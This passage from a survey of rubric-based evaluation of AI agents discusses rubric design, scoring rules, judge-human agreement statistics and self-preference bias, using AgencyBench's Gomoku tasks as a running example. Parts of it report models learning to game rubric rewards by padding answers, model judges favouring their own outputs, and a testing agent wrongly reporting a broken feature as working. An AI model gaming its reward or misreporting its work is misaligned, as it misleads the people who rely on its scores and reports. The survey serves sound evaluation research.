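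Examples from the weaker setups show how these misses happen. In one application, the "Create" button stopped working when there was text in the search box, and the agents almost never tried using both together. In another, clicking on Alex John in a list of contacts opened a chat with Taylor, and the agent typed "Hello Taylor!" and carried on. A Roman numeral converter turned 421 into CDXX, which is 420, and the agent noted that it "works normally".

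The software around the model also made a large difference here. With a simpler set of tools, the same Claude model found 42.1% of the bugs instead of 72.6%. Other models with the simpler tools found between 6.3% and 27.4%. Eighteen bugs were missed by all seven agents.

A rubric should prevent some of these failures. With an item requiring "Create" to work during a search, the tester would know exactly what to try. Bian and colleagues found that other systems became clearly more accurate when they received AppEvalPilot's test cases instead of planning their own. The 27.4% is therefore closer to the risk for faults that no rubric item mentions. It is not an error rate for AgencyBench, whose scripts follow the rubric.

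Recognising a fault can be hard even in a finished recording. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GUITestScape*, had models review recordings of agents testing Android apps and decide whether the agent had found a real fault. Three general-purpose models confirmed only 54% to 67% of the faults that people had confirmed. For layout faults, such as overlapping elements, they confirmed 15% to 45%. The team's own system first picks out the relevant moments of the recording, then applies separate checks to faults of appearance and of behaviour. It confirmed 97% overall, but only 77% without the first step.

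That system also receives a written description of how each app should behave, because the screen alone often doesn't show whether a behavior is a fault. Chen, Gao and colleagues give the example of a feedback form that returns the user to the home screen after submission, which is an intended shortcut in one app and a fault in another. Wang and colleagues had the same problem when they had Claude repair the bugs it had found. After a report that a "Reserve" button did nothing, Claude made it scroll to the list of rooms. The repair counted as a failure because the button opened the checkout in the original application, although a hotel's customers might have been happy with either.

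## What a rubric measures and what it misses

The fifth premise is that the rubric covers what matters. A browser agent can press every button on a page, but the score reflects only the items in the rubric. If the rubric leaves out something users need, or requires something nobody would notice, the score will be misleading even if the judge is perfect.

### What makes a good rubric item

A good rubric item contains one requirement that the task states or fairly implies and that a judge can check from the available evidence. For a Gomoku game, "the game refuses a stone on an occupied point" is a good item because a script can try the move and anyone who knows the game would expect the refusal.

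Most of the published Gomoku items contain several requirements. In the first item of the third task, a script plays nine moves that give Black a win. A function must then return "Black", a banner must announce the result, and the board must ignore further clicks. A page that meets the first two requirements but still accepts clicks fails the item on a strict reading, though a lenient judge might pass it.

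Model judges often credit an answer for meeting a criterion with several parts when it satisfies only some of them. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined 53,447 cases in which a model judge had credited a criterion that three stronger models all rejected. In 36% of them, the judge had made this mistake. A language model sorted the cases, and the answers were about medicine and science, so the share could differ for software.

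The last item of the fifth Gomoku task combines the most requirements. It tests a function that estimates memory use and also requires everything from the first four tasks to keep working. Those tasks have 16 items between them, so it is hard to tell from a verdict of "unmet" what went wrong.

The evaluator can often avoid this by asking the judge a narrower question. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a task in which an agent adds a request for a quiet room to a hotel booking. A program compares the booking and the support ticket with their expected final state. The model judge decides only whether the agent told the customer that the room depends on availability. An agent can say that in many ways, so an exact text match would not work.

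### Omissions, hidden demands and repeated penalties

Even if every item is clear, the list can leave out something important. The fourth Gomoku task asks for a way to save and restore games, and its list of deliverables says that a saved game must reappear when the page reloads. Under the rubric, the script presses the save button but then restores the game by calling a function directly. As printed, the rubric never requires anyone to press the load button or reload the page. A game could therefore meet all four items even if its load button doesn't work and it loses everything when the player closes the browser.

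Other items are too weak for their purpose. The memory item in the fifth task accepts invented numbers, so a function that always returns 1 would pass. The first task, however, is too strict about the position of the start button. A button 103 pixels from the left edge fails because it is one pixel outside the tolerance, although no player would notice the difference.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found similar weaknesses in widely used benchmarks. In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks involve requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket that allows no changes. The database should stay unchanged in these tasks, so an agent that does nothing passes all of them. KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics chips, varied the numbers in its test data but never the data's shape or layout, so it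 overestimated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

Zhu and colleagues distinguish two conditions that a benchmark should meet. *Task validity* means that an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. *Outcome validity* means that a positive result from the grader indicates the agent really succeeded. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity. Their checklist includes ways to find such flaws before release, such as running an automatic solver to confirm that each task is possible and investigating cases where agents pass only the hard tasks.

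A rubric can also penalise good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of a benchmark of 500 problems from real software projects. The benchmark's tests work like a rubric applied by a program. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

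| Flaw | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on one way of writing the solution | 49 | The tests load a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentions |
| Tests check something the description left out | 26 | The original repair fixed three faults, and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions one |
| Other flaws | 7 | – |

The Gomoku rubrics contain both kinds of flaw. They rely on hidden positions and identifiers that an agent can learn only through feedback, and the second task's rubric requires the status line to read "White to move". The query asks only for a status line, so a page that displays the equivalent "White's turn" would fail the item.

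Agents can also take different routes to the same result. Microsoft gives the example of a test that requires four tool calls in a fixed order. An agent that opened the support ticket first, or skipped an unnecessary look at the customer's profile, would fail this test even if it made the booking correctly. Microsoft therefore checks the records the agent leaves, unless the task requires or forbids a particular action.

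An agent can also lose marks more than once for the same fault. Each of the five Gomoku tasks has four items, and one item in each of the last four tasks requires earlier features to keep working. Suppose an agent makes the board 600 pixels wide instead of 640 and does everything else correctly. If all items count equally, the first task scores 75% and passes, so the simulated user sends no feedback. The agent then fails one item in each later task for the same mistake, losing five of the 20 items in total. A second failed item in any task would bring that task below the pass mark.

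To penalise only newly broken features, an evaluator could count a repeated requirement as failed only if the agent's work met it at the end of the previous task.

### How scoring rules change the result

The same verdicts can produce different scores depending on how the evaluator combines them. The third Gomoku task, for example, has four items, covering winning, replay, the log file and earlier features. Suppose the pass mark is 60% and two pages each miss one item. Page A never detects a winner, and page B writes a faulty log.

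| Scoring rule | Page A: no winner | Page B: faulty log |
|---|---|---|
| All items count equally | 75%, pass | 75%, pass |
| Weights of 50, 20, 10 and 20 | 50%, fail | 90%, pass |
| Equal items, but the page must recognise a winner | Fail | 75%, pass |
| The page must meet every item | Fail | Fail |

If every rubric item counts equally, a page whose game nobody can win scores no worse than one with an untidy log. Weighting the items separates the two pages, but passing enough minor items can still make up for a serious fault. A *must-pass item* prevents this, because a page that fails it fails overall. However, a single mistake by the judge on such an item can then fail the whole page, so these items should be few and easy to check.

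*Partial credit* within an item also changes the score. Suppose a page announces the winner correctly but still lets players place stones afterwards, so it meets two of the three parts of the winning item. If it meets all the other items, it scores 92% with partial credit and 75% without.

*Trace2Eval* (2026), a method for evaluating coding agents, based its criteria on the reasons people gave for preferring one result to another. Experts then divided the criteria into three groups, weighted 50%, 35% and 15% according to how much they thought each group mattered to users. Starting from users' reasons makes the list less likely to omit something users care about, but the weights still depend on the experts' judgement.

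The pass mark can also change how far apart two agents appear. In AcademiClaw, the benchmark of university students' tasks, each rubric is worth 100 points and the pass mark is 75. Lu and colleagues report the effect of raising it to 80.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 71.9 | 63.1 | 8.8 |
| Tasks with at least 75 points | 55.0% | 37.5% | 17.5 |
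| Tasks with at least 80 points | 46.2% | 23.8% | 22.4 |

Ranking two agents by pass rate instead of average score can reverse their order. Qwen3.5-397B had a higher average score than Gemini 3.1 Pro (64.7 against 64.3) but passed fewer tasks (40.0% against 43.8%). Both differences are small, and each model tried each task only once, so neither measure shows which model is better. A pass rate is useful if work below the pass mark is worthless to the user. Otherwise it discards information, because it treats 74 points the same as zero and 76 the same as full marks.

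### A share of items or an overall mark

Li and colleagues define AgencyBench's score as the share of criteria met, but their model judges give one overall mark from 0 to 10. A judge can therefore fail a game page that meets most criteria but never detects a winner, or pass a page that misses most of them.

Suppose a page for the second task plays perfectly but has three small flaws. The ring around the latest stone is 30 pixels wide, one more than the rubric allows. The status line reads "White's turn", and the board is eight pixels off-centre, when the limit is six. The page meets only the item about taking turns, so it scores 2.5 and fails. With an overall mark it would pass, because under the instructions a page whose core works but which misses minor constraints gets 6 or 7.

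The judges do not seem to have simply counted the printed items. Four equal items can only give a score of 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 or 10, but the vision judge's published marks for the third and fourth tasks were both 6, which rounding cannot explain. The judge may have formed an overall impression or counted the smaller requirements inside each item.

An overall mark lets the judge treat a missing winner as worse than a slightly wide ring, as most people would. But the judge then sets the weights, which may differ from one agent to the next. If the judge instead returns a verdict on each item, an evaluator can check each verdict and recalculate the score under another rule.

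### Rubrics fixed before anyone submits

SWE-Together avoids several of these problems by separating the writing of the rubric from the marking. For each task, a language model first writes a set of weighted goals that describe how the finished program should behave. These goals are then frozen, and a model judge applies them to every agent's work. For each goal, the judge decides whether the work meets it and gives supporting evidence, which may come from reading the code or running it. A program checks that the judge has covered every goal and calculates the score:

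Score = sum of the weights of the goals met

The weights add up to 1, and a run succeeds if it scores at least 0.85. If an agent meets goals with weights of 0.5 and 0.3 but misses one with a weight of 0.2, it scores 0.8 and fails.

The goals exist before any agent submits its work, so the judge cannot adjust them to suit a particular solution. They describe behaviour, so agents can choose their own function names and code structure. Wu and colleagues also produce ordinary tests for each task, but don't use them as the main score because they argue that fixed tests can enforce incidental details and miss requirements the user adds later.

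The drawback is that a model sets the criteria for success. It may also use the *reference patch*, the code change from the original recorded session. The patch shows what the user finally accepted, but it may contain behaviour that nobody requested. For example, if the patch happens to print a warning, the model might make that warning a goal. Once the rubric is frozen, every agent would be graded with the same mistake.

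Wu and colleagues tested the rubrics by using them to mark the reference patches. The patch reached the pass mark in 73 (78%) of the 93 tasks that had a usable one. Some of the other patches were incomplete, either because the original work was flawed or because the team had not recovered all of it. But about 35% of the goals that the patches missed concerned the process, such as finding the cause of a fault before editing or explaining the change to the user, which a grader cannot judge from the final code.

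Such goals can make a task impossible. If a goal that no patch can satisfy has a weight of 0.2, every submission scores at most 0.8 and fails. Wu and colleagues point out that these goals affect all agents alike, so comparisons between agents are largely unaffected. The success rates are harder to interpret. The best agent's 63% looks better when compared with the 78% for reference patches than with 100%, although the 63% and 78% cover slightly different sets of tasks.

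### How good the rubric writers are

Research on rubrics for written answers gives reasons to check the rubrics that models write. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites an experiment in which GPT-4o judged answers with 55.6% accuracy without a rubric and 42.9% with one that a model had written from a simple prompt. The survey also cites evidence that one model's rubrics are consistent with each other but differ considerably from another model's. Choosing a different model to write the rubrics could therefore change what a benchmark measures.

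*RubricRAG* (2026) gives a model rubrics for similar questions as examples, which brings the rubrics it writes closer to those that people write. Problems remain, including missing, invented and repeated criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives two examples of how faulty rubrics affect marking. One rubric omits an essential criterion, so a factual error goes unchecked, and the other is so vague that a wrong answer passes. *Rubricon* (2026), which improves rubrics automatically, recommends that human experts always review the result, and argues that this still takes much less time than writing rubrics from scratch.

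Experts also make mistakes when writing rubrics. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) compares model-written rubrics for financial research with expert-written ones, and finds that the expert rubrics in one benchmark list many facts that the question never requested. AgencyBench's rubrics come from experts and passed a unanimous review, but its Gomoku scenario has the same problem. A reviewer who already knows the solution may not notice that the query leaves something out, so it is better to have someone who has not seen the solution check for omissions.

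### Whether passing the checks means acceptable work

The most direct evidence comes from the people who would have to use the work. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers decide which changes a software project accepts. The four reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

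The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for the maintainers' strictness. Some of the rejected patches had poor code quality or broke other parts of the program, and others did not fix the reported problem.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written patches that the projects had already adopted. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below test pass rates, compared with 35 points before it.

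The baseline comes from only 47 patches, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, so an acceptance rate of 34% could be anywhere from 43% to 63% after adjustment. The maintainers also worked without their projects' usual automatic checks, and later models have overtaken the newest one in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The exact gap may have changed, but the study clearly shows that passing tests and being acceptable to maintainers are different standards.

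The agents in this study had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR suggests that better instructions or feedback could fix many of the problems. AgencyBench does provide feedback, but its simulated user lists only unmet rubric items. An agent would learn that its code is hard to maintain only if the rubric covered maintainability.

METR's results do not necessarily conflict with OpenAI's audit, because the two studies measured different things. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model had often failed and checked whether the tests could reject a correct solution. It found flawed tests or descriptions in 59.4% of the problems it audited. METR's maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems to see whether the tests had rejected a valid one, and found a valid patch for only one problem. A patch can be wrong even when the test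 is unfair. METR's sample is also small enough that the true rate could be as high as 18%.

Hidden requirements can also reward memorization. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the audit had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new option that the description did not clearly specify. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the option from the project's release notes. An equally skilled model that had not been trained on those notes would probably have failed.

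OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Human reviewers identified 249 broken tasks out of 731, while a review by AI agents under human supervision identified 200. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little and so let an incomplete repair pass. The human reviewers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents' review did so in 4.1%. Automated audits can therefore find many bad checks, but they may overlook some cases where a check is missing.

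### What happens when models train against a rubric

An agent can learn to satisfy a rubric without doing what the rubric is meant to measure. Two studies show this in language models rewarded during training for meeting rubric criteria. Both cover only written answers, mainly in medicine and science, but they test whether a higher rubric score means better work.

Mahmoud and colleagues separated the judge's mistakes from the rubric's gaps. With a weak judge, the model learned to exploit the judge's errors, and a stronger judge greatly reduced this. But even with the stronger judge, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded including things and had few criteria for what to leave out.

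*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces part of the problem to adding up points. In its medical experiment, training raised a small model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1. The model's score on separate criteria written by doctors, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

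The reason is that an easy rubric item can be worth as many points as a difficult one. The study edited the untrained model's answers and measured how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model can therefore gain more by adding details than by getting the main decision right.

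Grouping the same criteria, so that an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group, recovered about a third of the loss. The study's full method also gives each group a *failure clause*, a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points. Adding these clauses raised the score on the doctors' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. A language model, not doctors, applied those criteria, so the exact scores are uncertain. In writing and dialogue, however, judges without a rubric preferred the model trained on added points.

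Groups like these bring back the problem with items that have several parts, because the judge gives one verdict for the whole group. An evaluator can avoid this by having the judge decide each requirement separately and a program combine the verdicts. For the Gomoku game, the judge would decide whether the page recognises a win, whether it announces the win and whether it stops play. The program would give credit for handling wins only if all three verdicts were positive.

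## How to measure agreement between an automated judge and people

The sixth premise is that the judge applies the rubric as experts would. To test this, researchers have experts mark some of the work the judge has marked, then calculate how closely the two sets of marks agree. Different measures of agreement can give very different results for the same marks.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is *raw agreement*, the share of rubric items on which two raters give the same verdict. But raters can agree often by chance, especially when most items pass. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

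Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each passed items at random at their usual rate. Suppose an expert and a judge mark the same 100 items and agree on 88.

| | Both raters pass 50% | Both raters pass 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass the item | 44 | 84 |
| Both fail the item | 44 | 4 |
| Only the expert passes it | 6 | 6 |
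| Only the judge passes it | 6 | 6 |
| Raw agreement | 88% | 88% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.76 | 0.33 |

When both raters pass 90% of the items, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. The low figure is a useful warning, because the judge caught only four of the ten items the expert failed. A judge that passed everything would agree with this expert 90% of the time but have a kappa of zero. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the same warning about judges that accept most answers.

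Real studies show a milder version of this effect. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge and human annotators agreed on 89.3% of 664 rubric items, with a kappa of 0.76. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian university entrance exams, a judge agreed with one reviewer on 89.5% of 200 items, but kappa was only 0.69. The verdicts in *BLUEX v2* must have been more lopsided, which raises chance agreement.

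Kappa also depends on the share of items that are good. A judge that correctly labels 88% of good items and 88% of bad ones has a kappa of 0.76 when half the items are good, but 0.53 when 90% are. Comparing kappas from two benchmarks is therefore risky without knowing the share of good items in each.

### Marks on a scale

Cohen's kappa in its basic form treats a 7 and an 8 as a complete disagreement, just like a 0 and a 10. *Weighted kappa* penalises larger differences more:

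Weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed ÷ average penalty expected by chance)

With linear weights, the penalty is the difference between the two marks. With quadratic weights, it is the square of the difference, so small differences count for little compared with large ones. *Rank correlation* ignores the size of the marks and measures only how closely the two raters agree on the order of the work. A value of 1 means their orders are identical.

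Suppose an expert scores five submissions 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9 out of ten, and the judge scores each of them one point higher.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Identical marks | 0% |
| Unweighted kappa | −0.04 |
| Kappa with linear weights | 0.68 |
| Kappa with quadratic weights | 0.93 |
| Rank correlation | 1.00 |
| Submissions with at least 6 | Expert 40%, judge 60% |

An evaluator could truthfully report either no agreement or almost perfect agreement from these ten marks. Even the quadratic kappa of 0.93 does not show that the judge passes 50% more submissions than the expert.

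Treating near misses as full disagreements can also make a judge or a human rater look worse than they are. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people marked a chatbot's answers from 0 to 2, and often split between 1 and 2 on whether an answer was correct. A kappa that gave no credit for adjacent marks was lower than a measure that did.

### What AgencyBench's 0.93 could mean

Li and colleagues had four experts independently score 50 tasks using the rubrics. They report a kappa of 0.93 between the human and model scores, which run from 0 to 10, and conclude that the evaluation is reliable. The result is encouraging, but they omit several details needed to interpret it.

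The type of kappa matters most. If it is unweighted, a value of 0.93 means the judge gave the same mark as the experts about 94% of the time, assuming chance agreement of around 10% on an eleven-point scale, which would be remarkable. If it has quadratic weights, the judge could have been a full mark too generous every time, as in the example above. Li and colleagues might also have converted the marks to passes and fails first, in which case 0.93 would mean about 96% identical verdicts if half the work passed.

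It is also unclear how the four experts' marks were combined, which can affect the measured agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical studies, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%. Averaging the marks is another option, and would remove some of the individual differences between experts.

A judge can agree with people much more on some types of task than on others, and a single overall figure doesn't show this. If the 50 tasks matched the mix in AgencyBench as a whole, about 18 were games and only about five were front-end tasks, too few to show how well the judges mark web pages. In the Android tests by Chen and colleagues, the general-purpose judge that did worst on layout faults confirmed only 15% of them, but it confirmed 92% of the faults where an action got no response. A good overall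 figure for AgencyBench could similarly depend on tasks that are easy to mark.

Agreement also depends on how the work was chosen. Li and colleagues describe the 50 tasks as "held-out" but not as random, and do not name the agents whose work the experts marked. High agreement is easier to reach when most of the work is either excellent or hopeless. If the expert in the earlier example had given 5, 5, 6, 7 and 7, the same one-mark error would have produced a quadratic kappa of 0.62 instead of 0.93. Marks near the pass mark are harder to agree on, and they decide whether the simulated user sends feedback.

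GUITAR-Bench, the benchmark of agents that look for bugs, reports the same figure but also explains what was measured and how hard the cases were. Wang and colleagues used a model to decide whether an agent's bug report matched a known bug. They checked 60 of its decisions, including 15 near misses and 10 bugs whose symptoms appeared only on a later screen. Two people judged each case separately and then resolved their disagreements. The model matched their joint verdict in 96.7% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93. The kappa between the two people's separate verdicts was 0.87.

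### Why agreement between people is the right comparison

No judge can be expected to agree with experts much more than the experts agree with each other. A judge's kappa of 0.65 with experts is good if two experts also reach 0.65 with each other, but poor if they reach 0.90. AgencyBench's experts marked the work independently, so Li and colleagues could have calculated the agreement between them, but the paper does not report it.

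| Study | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| AgencyBench | Kappa 0.93, type not stated | Not reported |
| GUITAR-Bench | Kappa 0.93, with two people's joint verdict | Kappa 0.87 |
| *BLUEX v2* | Kappa 0.69 and 0.64, with each reviewer | Kappa 0.82 |

In *BLUEX v2*, the judge was clearly a weaker marker than a second person. The comparison in GUITAR-Bench favours the judge, which seems to beat people there, because it is measured against a joint verdict. A joint verdict contains fewer individual mistakes than either person's own verdict, so it is easier to agree with.

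People can disagree widely when grading the same work. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three examiners and three models mark 15 answers to a Thai bar exam from 0 to 10. The average weighted kappa was 0.47 between examiners and 0.71 between models. Most of the difference came from three answers on a point that the marking rules did not cover. A Gomoku page leaves less room for opinion than a legal essay, but nearly identical marks from people and models would still be unusual.

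The models may share the same mistakes, so their higher agreement does not show that they are better markers. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying rubrics without human labels made model judges agree more with each other but did not make them agree more with people. Adding more judges to a benchmark therefore does not replace comparing their judgments with people's.

*PaperBench* (2025) asks agents to reproduce machine-learning research and uses a model to judge whether they meet each item in a long rubric. To check the judge, the team graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared the two sets of verdicts using the F1 score. This score combines the share of items passed by the judge that the human graders also passed with the share of items passed by the human graders that the judge also passed. The judge built on o3-mini scored 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing.

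The judge's accuracy also varied with the type of requirement. It scored 0.94 on whether results matched the original paper, 0.82 on whether the code had run, and 0.72 on whether the agent had written the right code. The last type is closest to what AgencyBench's text judge checks. *PaperBench* treats the human grades as correct, so its test does not show how often a second expert would disagree with them. The judge cost $66 per paper, compared with an estimated $1,200 for an expert.

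*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, compares its automated grader's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other. The grader rates a model's deliverable as better than, worse than or as good as a professional's. It agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, with half credit when only one rater called a tie. Choosing a winner by coin toss would give 50% agreement, so the grader achieved about three quarters of the experts' agreement above chance. The team excluded 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader could not mark reliably, for example because they needed internet access.

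Newer models may mark better than these old judges, but the 2026 results are still mixed. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, a judge agreed with three experts on 79% of rubric items on average, with a kappa of 0.59.

### Right marks, right averages and right rankings

People use an automated judge's marks to support three different claims: that the judge marks each item correctly, that it gets an agent's average mark right, and that it ranks agents in the right order. Suppose agents A and B each submit 100 pieces of work.

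| Judge's errors | Verdicts that are right | True pass rates | Judged pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly fails 10 and wrongly passes 10 for each agent | 80% | A 60%, B 50% | A 60%, B 50% |
| Wrongly passes 10 for each agent | 90% | A 60%, B 50% | A 70%, B 60% |
| Wrongly fails 5 for A and wrongly passes 5 for B | 95% | A 60%, B 57% | A 55%, B 62% |

When the errors cancel out, the averages and the ranking are right even though a fifth of the verdicts are wrong. When the judge overrates both agents equally, only the ranking and the gap between the agents' averages can be trusted. The judge with the fewest wrong verdicts is the only one that ranks the agents in the wrong order, because its errors favour B.

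An evaluator should therefore test the claim that the benchmark is used to support. AgencyBench is used to rank agents, but its kappa measures agreement on marks for individual tasks. *LexRubric* compares the judge's and the experts' verdicts on items as well as their rankings of six models. *PaperBench* tried giving one mark to a whole group of items on one submission, and the total came close to the usual one at about a tenth of the cost. This suggests that the cheaper method can get a total right, but not that it would identify which items failed. Identifying them matters in a pipeline with feedback, because the simulated user passes the judge's errors on to the agent.

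### Correcting a pass rate for known errors

An evaluator who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can use a formula to correct the pass rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts the formula from a 1978 method for medical screening tests. *Sensitivity* is the share of good work that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of bad work that it fails.

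True pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 95% of good work and fails 80% of bad work, and it passes 60% of an agent's submissions. The share that is actually good is (0.60 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.80 − 1), or about 53%. If 53 of 100 submissions are good, the judge passes about 50 of them and about nine of the 47 bad ones, for a total of roughly 60.

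This judge makes weak agents look much better than they are and very strong agents look slightly worse. An observed rate of 30% implies a true rate of about 13%, while an observed 90% implies about 93%. If the judge's error rates are the same for every agent, the agents' ranking does not change, but every gap between them shrinks to three quarters of its true size.

The formula can also set the required pass rate in advance, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does with failure rates. To show that an agent truly passes at least 60% of tasks, an evaluator using this judge would need an observed pass rate of at least 65%, plus a margin for chance.

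To estimate the error rates, experts have to mark a sample of work that the judge has also marked. Researchers call this *calibration*, which is unrelated to the calibration error used earlier for simulated users. A small sample leaves the estimates very uncertain. The table below continues the example for an agent tested on 138 tasks, the number in AgencyBench, with 50 further submissions marked by both the experts and the judge. The ranges are approximate and assume that the tasks are independent.

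| How the evaluator uses the 50 expert marks | Estimate of the true pass rate |
|---|---|
| Corrects the judge's pass rate with the formula | 53% ± 16 points |
| Ignores the judge and uses the experts' pass rate | 53% ± 14 points |
| Starts from the experts' pass rate and adjusts it using the judge's marks | 53% ± 10 points |

The formula gives a worse estimate here than the expert marks alone. Lee and colleagues found the same problem with seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better. None was accurate enough for corrected scores to give a better estimate than the same number of human marks used directly. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad work has to be right more than about 85% of the time for the formula to improve on the human marks, even if the judge marks an unlimited amount of work.

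The adjustment in the last row is called PPI++. It compares the judge's average on all the work with its average on the experts' sample, and shifts the experts' pass rate based on the difference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that PPI++ gives more precise estimates than the formula. But it generally needs expert marks for every agent, while the formula can reuse one sample for many agents if the judge's error rates stay the same.

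### When the judge makes different mistakes for different agents

That condition can fail. Suppose agent A completes 60% of its tasks correctly and agent B completes 55%. The judge passes 90% of A's correct work and 10% of its incorrect work, so A's observed pass rate is 58%. It passes 95% of B's correct work and 30% of its incorrect work, perhaps because B's faults are harder to see. B's observed pass rate is then 66%, so B appears eight points better than A when it is actually five points worse.

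Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports that Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology exam questions with known answers.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead over Qwen | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Judge's verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Formula with one shared sample | −33.0 | −21.8 |
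| PPI++ with a sample for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Both judges ranked the models in the wrong order, and correcting their scores with a shared sample made the error much larger. PPI++ recovered the right order but overstated the better model's lead. Fiedler treats a low *Youden's J* (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) as a warning sign. J is zero when a judge cannot tell good work from bad. With Mistral Large as judge, J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, so Mistral Large could barely tell Gemma's right answers from the wrong ones.

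On mathematics questions, J was higher and differed less between the two models, whose true scores were almost equal. The judges still scored Gemma about four points lower, and the shared correction widened the gap to between six and nine points. Small leads are therefore unreliable even when a judge seems to treat both agents alike.

A judge's errors may be unequal because it favors its own work or related models' work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with rubric items that a program can check, so that taste could not explain the verdicts. When an answer failed an item, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it wrongly if the answer was their own. For example, a judge might wrongly pass 20% of other models' failing answers but 30% of its own. If two agents each truly pass half their tasks and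 the judge passes 95% of successful work, the agent built on the judge's own model would score 62.5% and the other 57.5%. On medical conversations, where the rubric items are more subjective, the bias changed scores by up to ten points. Using several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

A model may rank its own answers highly because they really are better, so self-preference is hard to separate from quality. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes studies in which simple comparisons mixed the two. To separate them, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had different judges rank the same answers to medical questions. Judges placed answers from their own model family 1.27 positions higher than other judges did. They favoured their own answers by 1.26 positions without a rubric and 1.22 with one, so rubrics made little difference. The 1.27 figure includes each judge's own answers, so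 the study cannot show that judges also favour answers from other models in their family.

AgencyBench uses Claude-4-Sonnet as the text judge for two Claude agents and Gemini-2.5-Pro as the vision judge for Gemini-3-Pro. Nobody has measured whether either judge favours models from its own family in this benchmark, and the published scores are not enough to tell. Gemini-3-Pro scored highest on games and front-end pages, the two categories where the Gemini judge supplies half the mark, but it may simply be good at them. GPT-5.2, which is from neither judge's family, came first overall. In Fiedler's biology test, a Gemma judge underrated the Gemma model, so a judge does not always favour its own family.

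In *GDPval*, a grader based on GPT-5 agreed less with experts on the output of capable OpenAI models. The paper links this to evidence that models favour their own answers, although lower agreement alone does not show whether the grader rated that output too high or too low.

Even a small preference could affect AgencyBench's ranking, because two Claude models and Gemini-3-Pro are almost level in second to fourth place. On tasks that only the text judge marks, an extra half mark out of ten would raise an agent's score by five points. The kappa of 0.93 does not rule out such a preference, because it combines all the work in one figure. Experts could test for one by marking work from Claude and other agents without knowing which model produced it, and comparing the judge's error rates for the two groups.

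### A minimum human check

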